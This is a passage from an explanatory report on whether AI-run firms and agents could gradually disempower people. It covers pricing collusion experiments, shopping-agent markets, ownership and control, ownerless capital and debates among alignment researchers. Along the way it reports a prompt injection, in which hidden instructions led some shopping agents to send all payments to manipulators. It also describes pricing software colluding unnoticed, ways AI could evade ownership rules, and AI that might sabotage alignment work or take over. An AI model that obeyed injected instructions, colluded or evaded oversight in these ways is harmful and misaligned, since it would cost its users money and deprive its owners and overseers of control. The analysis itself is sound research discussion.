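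A company could hardly let its software make hundreds of thousands of pricing mistakes. Language models avoid this problem because they start with some knowledge of how markets work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 much the same task for only 300 rounds. In each round, the model received the recent prices and sales, its own earlier notes, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, yet prices stayed above the competitive level.

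Small changes in the prompt's wording substantially affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt reminded the model that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given the other prompt expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war. A manager writing either prompt would probably have considered it harmless.

People never lost control of prices in these experiments, since either seller's owner could have set a different price. But the owner might not know that the software was colluding, and would have little reason to investigate while profits were good. Customers could lose some influence even if shareholders keep all of theirs. One way customers influence firms is by buying elsewhere, which works badly if every seller's software has learned not to compete.

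The simulated markets leave out new competitors, changing costs and large buyers who can bargain, but some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices. The software only set prices, and people ran everything else.

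### When households have agents of their own

Customers can use AI too. An AI representative is a system that advises, bargains or acts for one person or group. A shopper's representative could compare hundreds of sellers and haggle even when a person wouldn't bother. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* argues that the contest between these representatives and automated firms will decide whether households or companies keep the savings from AI. Meta already offers a free app that negotiates deals and completes purchases.

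*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. In it, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or tradespeople among 300 business agents, asked for offers and paid. The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value of the purchase to that customer minus its price. When the search tool supplied the right candidates, the best models got customers close to the highest possible gain.

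Shopping agents did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. The agents often chose worse when shown more options. Some business agents also tried to manipulate the shopping agents with fake credentials or instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but hidden instructions got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulators. Newer models may be harder to fool. Still, if shopping agents reward speed, firms will compete on speed, and customers will get less of what they wanted even though each has a loyal agent.

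In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a budget of $100. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

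Anthropic ran three further versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were around 12% to 13% of the price. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both used Opus.

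So a good agent can shift bargaining power to the person who has it, which supports the hopeful view of household agents. But the same effect would favour companies if they could afford better models than their customers. The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the others did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A household that can't tell when its agent is getting a worse deal has little reason to switch to a better one.

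The experiment also gives limited evidence of how much people directed their agents. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices people had set in their interviews. People influenced the result through those asking prices and by saying what they wanted, but had little effect on how their agents got it.

Anthropic's employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the company describes the study as a pilot. The study did not compare the agents with people bargaining for themselves, or test a household's agent against a company's. Those comparisons would be better evidence of whether such agents could offset the pricing power that firms gain from their own software.

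### Does any real company run without human managers?

No company is publicly known to operate without people. Andon Labs comes closest in its ambitions. Its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety provided by human oversight a mirage. But the company's eight people sign the leases, employ the shop's staff and, according to the SFGate reporter, approve what Luna does. By this report's definition, Andon Market is arguably an AI-run firm, since Luna makes most of the operating decisions, but people still own it, supervise it and can close it at any time.

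The gift shop would also be easy to close, because it loses money and nobody depends on it. The production web becomes dangerous only when AI-run firms are so profitable and so deeply embedded in the economy that their owners don't want to stop them and nobody else can. The shop provides no evidence about how the owners of such firms would behave.

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company, and opened a waiting list for a research preview. If people hand working businesses to it, they will have to decide how much of its work to check. Profitable businesses will be the most useful to study, because their owners may prefer not to intervene, whereas the owner of a failing business has a strong reason to do so.

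## Would owning the firms keep people in charge?

Andon Labs' founders can dismiss Luna, the AI that manages their shop, whenever they like because they own the shop. Many people expect ownership to work the same way across an automated economy. In their view, even if AI systems did all the work, people who held the shares would receive the profits and the AI managers would be their employees.

Rob Wiblin objected that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the wealth those systems create flows back to people and leaves them richer and in a sense more empowered than ever. He raised this with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, in an interview recorded in August 2025. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, took the point further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that once nobody earns wages, all income comes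 from capital, which people own. He also saw no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves, since an owner who lets her AI make money without supervision can compete as hard as anyone and still keep the profit.

In some ways an AI manager is easier to employ than a human one. It has no legal claim to a salary or to its job, and its owner can copy it, replace it or read every message it has sent. Even if AI systems were paid, Davidson thought competition among easily copied workers might push their wages down to what it costs to run them, leaving them little to save. A commenter answered that competition should in theory eliminate company profits too, yet some companies earn more than their costs and keep growing.

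Ownership matters more as wages become a smaller share of income. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP falls toward zero as computing power grows. People might still work, for about what it would cost to have a computer do the same job, but nearly all income would go to whoever owns the computers.

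### Income, title and control

Owning something usually means receiving its income, holding legal title to it, and deciding what happens to it. A baker who runs her own shop does all three, but the owners of larger organisations often do only some of them.

| | Income | Legal title | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker who owns and runs a shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pension saver | Yes, in retirement | Through a fund | Hardly any |
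| Heir to a family trust | Yes | No, the trustees have it | Little |
| Chief executive with few shares | A salary | Very little | Yes |

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the split between shareholders and managers in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Many large American companies had so many small shareholders that none held enough stock to direct the managers. The shareholders owned these companies and received the dividends, but the managers, who often owned very little stock, ran them and largely chose their own successors.

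Small shareholders have good reason to stay passive. Suppose someone holds $1 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion, and suspects that closer supervision would raise its value by 1%. The company would gain $1 billion, but she would gain only $10,000. If it costs $50,000 to find out whether she is right, she won't investigate, and neither will anyone else in her position.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that AI will further weaken owners' control over companies. He writes that investors can already do little more than stop the worst abuses, because managers know the business and investors have many other investments. AI managers would work faster than their owners, know far more, and operate in new industries that few people understand. People could therefore lose practical control of companies long before they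 lose their shares.

But AI could also help the owners. If an AI representative could investigate a company for $50 instead of $50,000, a shareholder with $10,000 at stake would pay for it. The representative could also find thousands of like-minded shareholders and organise a vote. Owners already regain control of companies sometimes, usually when an investment fund buys a large stake and replaces the board. The cost of supervision could fall faster than companies become harder to understand, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

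Attentive owners might still choose not to keep people involved. The owner in Davidson's example gives up supervision to stay competitive, so she keeps the income and the title but loses control. She may not mind if the AI reliably does what she would have wanted, but the ownership argument alone does not show that it will.

### What happens to people's share of wealth

Suppose people own every share of an AI-run firm worth $1 billion. If it earns 20% a year and reinvests everything, after ten years it will be worth about $6.2 billion, and people will still own all of it. AI managers may have made every decision in that time, but reinvesting the profits hasn't transferred any wealth from people to AI. If every firm is like this one, people's share of wealth need not fall, even if they lose all control.

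The owners of this firm also haven't received any money. An owner can raise cash by selling shares to someone else, but people as a group can consume more only if firms pay them dividends or make things for them. An AI manager that always has a good reason to reinvest could leave its owners with valuable shares but no dividends for decades. They can order it to pay a dividend as long as it still follows their orders, so their income ultimately depends on control, though it may take a long time for anyone to notice that control has been lost.

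The result is different if some capital has no human owner. Suppose this capital starts as 1% of the total and grows faster than human wealth by a constant rate *g* a year. To reach parity, it must grow 99-fold relative to human wealth, which by the same arithmetic as in Illustration 3 takes 4.6/*g* years:

- 92 years if *g* is 0.05
- 31 years if *g* is 0.15

The initial share matters less than one might expect. Capital that started at 0.01% of the total would take about twice as long to reach parity (184 or 61 years).

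A gap in growth could arise because people spend money. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year, and all earnings on capital without owners are reinvested. If people spend a quarter of their earnings, *g* is 0.05. If they spend three-quarters, it is 0.15. In the second case, people are more than four times as rich at parity as they were at the start. This is still relative disempowerment, because they have lost half of their share of the economy even though their wealth grew every year.

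The first case requires no change in the law. In the second, someone has to separate the capital from its human owners, since AI systems can't currently own property. A legislature could do this openly by granting AI systems legal personhood, but someone could also do it with existing legal tools. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI in charge because people would be less reliable guardians, and has it reinvest the earnings from its discoveries. The AI does what the founder asked, but no living person receives the income or has a say in how the foundation uses it.

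US law generally makes foundations spend at least 5% of their assets each year. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that this rule would have little effect in a fully automated economy, where capital would probably earn many times more than 5% a year.

AI systems could also evade the rules on ownership. A person could pose as the owner while an AI system kept the money. Companies could own one another in a ring, so that no chain of ownership ended with a person. Software could hold digital currency that no person had the password to. Small sums might escape notice, but 1% of the world's capital is worth trillions of dollars, and a functioning government could find and seize much of it. The calculation therefore holds only if the law permits ownerless capital or governments are too weak or uninterested to stop it.

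### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge compares people in an automated economy to landowners before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners held most of the capital, which was farmland, and dominated politics. Over the next 100 to 200 years, they went from being the most powerful group in society to a minor one at best, even though industry needed vast investments in canals, railways and factories, which ought to have suited people who already had money. The decline was violent in some countries and peaceful in others.

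Millidge attributes the decline partly to a change in what counted as capital. Land earned a steady, familiar return. Factories earned much more but were riskier, and landowners knew little about them. Investing in a bit of everything would have helped, but most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Many of these firms began with a small loan and grew from their own profits, so they never needed much of the landowners' money.

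Landowners also had trouble charging industrialists what their land was worth. Suppose a field leaves a tenant farmer £20 a year beyond what his family needs to live. The landlord knows roughly what the field yields, so he can charge nearly £20 in rent. Now a manufacturer who could earn £500 a year on the same field asks to rent it. The landlord doesn't know how much a cotton mill can earn, so he asks for £40, twice what the farmer could pay, and the manufacturer keeps £460. Millidge expects people who invest in AI-run businesses to make the same mistake.

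He adds that it is "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep one's share of a growing economy without capturing all of the new value. Even a leak of 1% compounds. This is correct as far as it goes, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose the old owners lose a fixed fraction *L* of the returns on their capital to newcomers, who reinvest it at the same rate. By the time the economy has grown to *G* times its original size, the old owners' share is

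*G*^(−*L*).

If the economy grows a thousandfold and 1% of new wealth leaks away from the old owners, they still have 93% of all wealth. If 50% leaks away, they have about 3%. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, so his conclusion holds if AI receives the share that newcomers receive now, but a 1% leak would not threaten anyone for a very long time.

What owners lose through leaks today goes to other people, as did what the landowners lost. A manufacturer could own his factory, borrow against it, take a landlord to court and leave his fortune to his children. An AI system that builds a successful company can do none of this, and the company belongs to whoever owns the system. New forms of capital could therefore ruin many owners without reducing the share that people hold as a group. Millidge's analogy supports his conclusion only if AI systems can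 keep what they earn. He assumes they can when he writes about "independent AI agents". He thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents, but expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes, through malice, or because firms gradually give their systems more autonomy.

The analogy also depends on which skills are scarce. Millidge notes that few people knew how to run a factory while many had land to rent, so the industrialists could set the terms. Investors similarly compete for a few talented startup founders. But a firm can copy an AI entrepreneur as many times as it can afford to. Talent would then be plentiful and money to run the copies scarce, so the people with money would regain the stronger position.

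Some landed families lost their fortunes because an heir gambled or managed the estate badly. We can infer little from such losses about the future of people as a group, because somebody else acquired what the heir lost. The losses would matter more if people were generally bad at looking after wealth and AI systems were buying what they sold.

Many landowners stayed rich. The third Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines. The Grosvenor family's fields on the edge of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. Millidge thinks that aristocrats' descendants probably live better than they would have without industrialisation, because a minor rich person today has modern medicine and easy travel. But Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.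 Neither gives figures. The history shows that a class can own nearly everything at the start of an economic revolution and still lose its dominance, but it is little guide to whether people would lose theirs, or how quickly.

### Why existing owners might gain instead

Trammell and Patel reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated equipment, each additional piece earned less and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%.

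Full automation would remove that limit, because robots can operate the extra equipment and build more robots. Capital's share of income would then rise toward 100%. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with the people who are richest when the change happens, or with those among them who save the most, take the right amount of risk, and stop their heirs from spending the money. AI investment advisers and well-designed family trusts would make it easier to protect a fortune from careless heirs.

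Trammell and Patel also expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones. Founders and early employees now receive much of the growth of young companies, so investors who were already rich don't collect all of it. Trammell and Patel write that this will end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Millidge, by contrast, expects AI entrepreneurs to be the new industrialists.

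Rudolf, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, makes a similar prediction in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX, but SpaceX went on to achieve far more. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about an investor's offer. These problems disappear once somebody has built a good AI system, because anyone who can pay for the computers can have another copy. Rudolf therefore expects people who own a lot of capital at that point to keep their lead permanently, and everyone else to lose the chance to work their way up.

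Scott Alexander was less sure that the ranking by wealth would be permanent. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he listed several things that could upset it, including taxes passed by voters and fortunes divided among many children. He also imagined a government that paid everyone $50,000 a year while investments grew a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half the payment would have $25 million after one year, while a billionaire would have become a trillionaire, 40,000 times richer than the saver. The ranking would be much the same, but few people would call the saver powerless.

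Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects that they assume without argument that people will remain the main holders of capital. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the patient savers who end up with everything will be AI systems, as in the second calculation above. If they aren't, he thinks they may find it hard to do business at all. This second point seems weaker, because employees buy, sell and sign contracts for companies they don't own, and an AI agent could do the same for its owner.

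In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it has value because the state is able and willing to protect it by force. Economists can usually take this for granted, but not when they forecast who will own everything in a century. Duvenaud raised the same worry with Wiblin, comparing people in an automated economy to a "useless head of state". They would own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without contributing to it or understanding it, so the machines and officials running it might stop honouring their claims. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for this, and that people might well go on collecting a small rent forever.

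### Index funds and taxes

Davidson and Kulveit argued about some of these points in the comments on Davidson's post. Kulveit summarized Davidson as believing that everyone can own index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, and that the state can tax AI. He doubted that either would be enough.

Like Millidge, he first objected that an index fund can't cover a rapidly changing economy. Suppose companies on the stock market are worth $100 billion and grow by 5% a year, while private startups are worth $10 billion and grow by 40%. After ten years, the listed companies are worth $163 billion and the startups $289 billion. Investors in a fund that held every listed company are 63% richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 91% to 36%.

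Such a gap could plausibly arise. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Small investors can sometimes own part of a startup indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI, but they miss much of the startup's early growth.

Davidson replied that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds, because their AI systems could find and fund new companies for them, as venture capitalists do for wealthy clients. Davidson thought this would fail only if the AI badly disregarded its clients' wishes. Someone answering for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers were. Another commenter responded that the legal restrictions on investing limit AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions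 would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

His argument is stronger here. If an index fund misses the best companies, its investors lose ground to founders and venture capitalists, who are also people. Most people could lose their share of the economy because indexing is difficult, but people as a group would lose theirs only if the best companies had no human owners.

Kulveit's second objection was that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people would rely on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The answer on Kulveit's behalf was that wages limit the damage if the state fails. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. In an automated economy, almost everybody would be in the pensioner's position. This is a good reply because even if the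 state is no more likely to fail than before, far more people would have nothing to fall back on if it did.

Kulveit also argued that people might have no say over income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected customs duties for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these duties and could spend the money, but today he has almost no say. A commenter objected that English kings hardly lost their power gradually. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later kings gave up the rest partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. On that reading, the monarchy is a better analogy for a takeover by force, though it still shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

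### People who own little

The claim that people will own the economy leaves open how many of them will. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the shares households held in listed companies. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Imagine a country of 100 people who own its companies in those proportions. Nobody earns wages, and their only income is the $10 million a year that the companies pay out, an average of $100,000 per person.

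| | Income per person | With a 10% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Richest person | $5.4 million | $4.87 million |
| Next 9 people | $433,000 | $400,000 |
| Next 40 people | $15,000 | $23,500 |
| Poorest 50 people | $2,000 | $11,800 |

People own everything in this country, but with one vote per share, one person can outvote the other 99 at every company meeting. The modest tax makes the poorest half almost six times richer but changes none of those votes. Growth could help too, since a tenfold rise in payouts would give each of the poorest 50 people $20,000 without any tax. Mowshowitz similarly says that a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort in a rich automated economy. But people without capital would have no bargaining power, and he regards whatever they received as charity, even if it came from the government.

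The example leaves out houses, which make up about half of the wealth of poorer Americans. Trammell and Patel don't expect houses to gain much from automation, because a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy. Land may eventually become scarce, but very little of a typical house's value is in the land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a home therefore wouldn't give a family a stake in the part of the economy that was growing.

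Davidson suggested giving everyone some capital, paid for by taxes on AI. The law would require people to invest the money and let them spend only the returns. If this worked, people would have a growing income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. In the 100-person country, the government could move a tenth of all shares into equal personal accounts, which would have the same effect on incomes as the tax. People would also get the votes attached to the shares, though the richest person would still have 49% of all votes and would rarely need many allies to win a vote.

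People in poor countries could be left out altogether. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and make better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the workers are no longer needed, so that each country's relative income would depend on how much capital it already had. Natural resources would help only a few countries, since they account for roughly 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. A basic income financed by American AI companies would reach American citizens first, and Rudolf doubts that paying it to anyone else would be politically possible, even for the United States.

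## Would the problem disappear if every AI did what its owner wanted?

An owner who lets an AI system run her company unsupervised loses little if the system keeps doing what she would have wanted, a property called intent alignment. In the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Paul Christiano argued that the production web would be hard to explain if every AI-run firm had this property. A firm run by aligned AI would also be fully automated, join the same network of trades, and produce about as efficiently as any rival. He asked where such a firm would end up spending its resources against its shareholders' wishes. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI should work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming could also explain the danger to its board.

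### Critch's answer

Critch replied with a story in which an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, and the directors correct it when it drifts from what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them, even after it warns that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, and Critch pointed to competition law as one reason. Each company ends up serving people a little worse than before, even though its AI system has followed its instructions.

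Christiano said such a system was plainly misaligned. An AI isn't trying to do what you want if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask, and you can prevent this only by checking on it every day.

They were partly arguing about what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and worried that small shortfalls would multiply, like the uncorrected errors in Alexander's long supply chain. Another commenter suspected that they were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a few people can do a check-in within a couple of days, an AI system that skips it starts out only slightly misaligned. If it takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the system was probably never well aligned.

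They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by caring about people. Critch thought that organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more would tend to beat those with other goals. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their returns and one person reinvested only 95%, her share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The formula for leaks in the previous section gives a smaller loss, with her keeping 69% of her original share. Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a decisive advantage early on.

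Critch suggested that this advantage might come partly from cooperation, because the parts of rival countries that care only about production might cooperate with each other better than the countries do. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese manufacturers would be outcompeted by one that sold them, so competition should eliminate such cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that served their owners well could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to firms that neglect people.

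Christiano had the better argument on this point. Carl Shulman agreed with him, and thought that AI that tried to help its user and didn't lie would remove most of the risk. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it gave companies a reason to release AI before it was aligned. Critch was not persuaded. He put the chance that rival cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at no more than about 3%.

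### Would owners ask for advice?

The argument resumed in 2025, after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that people would ask their AI systems how a proposed way of running a company or a government would affect them. If an honest system told them they would end up powerless, they would choose something else. They wouldn't need to cooperate with anyone to do this, because a director who gives away control of her company loses something she wants for herself.

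Greenblatt later wrote that the problem would be mostly solved if people had aligned AI representatives to help them use the power they already have. He also favoured interoperability, meaning that AI companies would have to let others adapt their models to serve particular users. His claim was fairly narrow, though. He expected some people to stay in control, but thought a small group might hold most of the power and that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

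Tom Davidson went further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's control. He described people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and said that keeping every decision for themselves might be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI were about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

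Davidson is right that people can get more of what they want by doing less themselves. A woman who hires a good lawyer may win her case without writing a letter, but she can still dismiss the lawyer. An owner who hands her firm to AI keeps that kind of control only if the system gives up the work when she asks and something else can take it over.

Jan Kulveit expected organisations, which build and deploy most AI, to align it to themselves. He argued that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the organisations they seem to run, in return for money and status. He imagined a citizen asking an honest assistant whether people were losing power. The assistant says yes, and that only a major reform of government would help. It then offers mental health advice, explaining that its overseers won't let it assist with such a reform.

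Greenblatt thought that people in charge of organisations would be too shrewd to let this happen, because they would want AI that answered to them rather than to a mission statement. Davidson similarly asked why officials wouldn't see the danger and change the AI's goals. These replies are good for someone with a controlling stake but weaker for a small shareholder. In an example from the comments on Critch's post, a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a small shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she also owns. AI that maximises the share price then serves the company but leaves her worse off. When a million shareholders want different things, a higher share price may be the only goal that most of them accept.

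David Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that owners wouldn't have time to ask. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he wrote, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to decide is committing suicide. But Greenblatt hadn't claimed that people would make every decision. A board can let AI make 10,000 decisions a day and still ask once a quarter whether it is losing control of the company. As in the law firm example, the delay affects only work that has to wait for a person.

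Honest advice can also be wrong. A commenter on Critch's post described AI systems that sincerely persuade their governments to threaten automatic retaliation, and so cause a war that nobody wanted. The leaders trust the systems' advice because the systems have done well at everything else. Shulman replied that AI capable enough to be trusted with retaliatory weapons should also be able to forecast the risk.

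People might also be unable to buy honest advice from AI. Trying to make the best case against his own position, Davidson imagined customers who prefer AI that flatters them and AI companies that find the truth about their products embarrassing. He didn't find this very likely. AI has to be truthful where users can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to what they can't check. The companies' own employees would also want a truthful version for themselves.

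### A successor that is probably aligned

Krueger's more serious objection applies even if the AI is intent aligned. In this scenario, the AI tells its owner that it can build a successor. The successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but if it is, the company will beat its competitors. The owner says yes without having been deceived by anyone, and her AI has done what she asked.

If she accepts five such offers, and the risks are independent, the chance that her AI is still aligned is

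0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%.

If 100 companies each did this with their own systems, an average of about 41 would end up with AI that no longer served its owner. Yet accepting could be sensible each time. Suppose an owner has a 50% chance of going bankrupt if she refuses. If losing control of the company is no worse for her than bankruptcy, she should take the 10% risk. But her competitors receive the same offer, and if they all accept, they all run the risk and nobody gets ahead.

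The 59% figure assumes that the risk never falls and that nobody repairs an AI system that has gone wrong. If each new generation helped to make the next one safer, and the risk halved every time, the chance after five steps would be 82%, and it would stay above 81% however many steps followed. Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about which of these patterns is more realistic. Greenblatt thinks that safety has a one-time cost, after which AI can keep its successors aligned. Krueger expects companies to keep having to choose between safety and performance. He also argued that even a perfectly aligned system would be hard to recognise, because strong evidence of alignment will be expensive, and that companies settling for "seems aligned" will release their products sooner.

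Davidson argued that millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could work on alignment for years while AI spread through the economy. If they were already reasonably well aligned, they would probably solve the problem. If they sabotaged the work, people would face a power-seeking AI, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment. He admitted that the work might still fail, for example because nobody can say precisely what people would want after careful thought. No experiment has tested any of this on AI systems that design their own successors.

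Krueger illustrated his view with two teams of people and AI. Only the team with more power at the end of a week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while Team B asks for as much as possible while keeping its people in charge. He predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt objected to the winner-takes-all rule but worked out a version of it. In it, B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If alignment is already solved, B wins almost half the time, because its AI can pursue power just as hard and let people decide later how to use it. If alignment is not solved, B stops for a month to work on it, and then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which is a one-in-three chance. If the month's work succeeds half the time, people stay in control in one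 case out of six. Greenblatt called this a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment, but the distinction makes little difference to the people who lose. On his numbers, better alignment research would probably help a great deal, as would an agreement that let B take its month without falling behind.

### Two loyal AI systems and a result neither owner wants

Rival owners can get a bad result even if both their AI systems are perfectly loyal. Suppose two freight companies with such systems each make $10 million a year. Both limit their speed so that auditors and regulators can follow what the freight network is doing. If only one drops this limit, it takes $3 million of the other's profits. But each company that drops it makes the network harder to understand or correct. Both owners rely on the network for food and medicine, and each would pay $2 million a year to prevent each such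 loss of oversight.

Each cell in this table shows what the outcome is worth in millions of dollars, first to owner A and then to owner B.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A drops the limit** | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A gains $1 million by dropping the limit, and the same is true for B. Both AI systems therefore correctly recommend dropping it, and both owners end up with $6 million instead of $10 million. Honest advisers can't prevent this, because the owners could study the whole table and still make the same choice. A commenter on this debate compared it to climate change, where governments have had detailed, accurate warnings for years but have still done too little together.

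The result depends on who suffers the harm. If dropping the limit cost an owner another $2 million because her own AI might stop paying her, she would keep the limit whatever her rival did. Greenblatt seems to have this sort of loss in mind when he writes that selfishness is enough. Christiano's objection also works well here, since an aligned AI would keep paying her. But an AI's loyalty to its owner does nothing to reduce the damage that each firm does to everybody else.

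The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces its workers with AI also reduces what those workers can spend. If there are *N* firms, a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of the lost demand falls on the others, which is half with two firms and 99% with 100. Each owner therefore has less reason to avoid replacing workers as the number of firms grows, even though all of them lose sales. Spreading power across thousands of firms would reduce the risk of a single tyrant, but it would also worsen this trap.

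Davidson expected leaders to escape such traps because they deal with each other repeatedly. In the freight example, an owner who drops the limit gains $1 million in the first year, but if her rival then drops it too, she loses $4 million in every later year. The pricing programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues kept prices high by the same logic. Davidson pointed out that only a few countries and a few large companies lead in AI, which makes such cooperation easier. It would be much harder among thousands of freight companies, because none could punish one cheat without hurting all the rest.

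### Could AI representatives make a deal?

The owners might do better with a contract. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain their way to the best joint outcome if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs little. In practice, bargaining often costs too much. A noisy airport may disturb 50,000 people, and nobody will negotiate with each of them, but AI representatives could. Shahidi and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents are likely to cut the costs of searching, negotiating and trading dramatically. Seb Krier makes decentralised bargaining part of a hopeful vision of life with advanced AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

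Critch also hoped that AI-run companies could strike bargains with each other. He wanted more researchers to study how, because companies already have strong reasons to make their AI obedient and much less reason to work on bargaining. Several commenters asked why aligned AI wouldn't invent the bargaining methods itself. An AI chief executive that foresaw the freight companies' problem could propose a deal to its board and then take it to the rival company. That seems right as long as the AI is good at bargaining before the companies lock themselves in.

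The firms would still have to enforce the deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that even free negotiation would fail. A deal between a firm and its own workers leaves out the other firms that lose sales, and a deal among the firms collapses because each gains by breaking it. But the second conclusion holds only if nobody can punish a firm for breaking the deal. In the freight example, a fine of more than $1 million would be enough if every breach were caught. If auditors caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $4 million.

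If there are only two companies, neither has a reason to refuse a contract that takes effect only when both sign, since refusing leaves each with $6 million. With 500 companies, any one of them can block a contract that needs every signature, or demand a bribe to sign it, while a contract that doesn't need them all rewards the companies that stay out.

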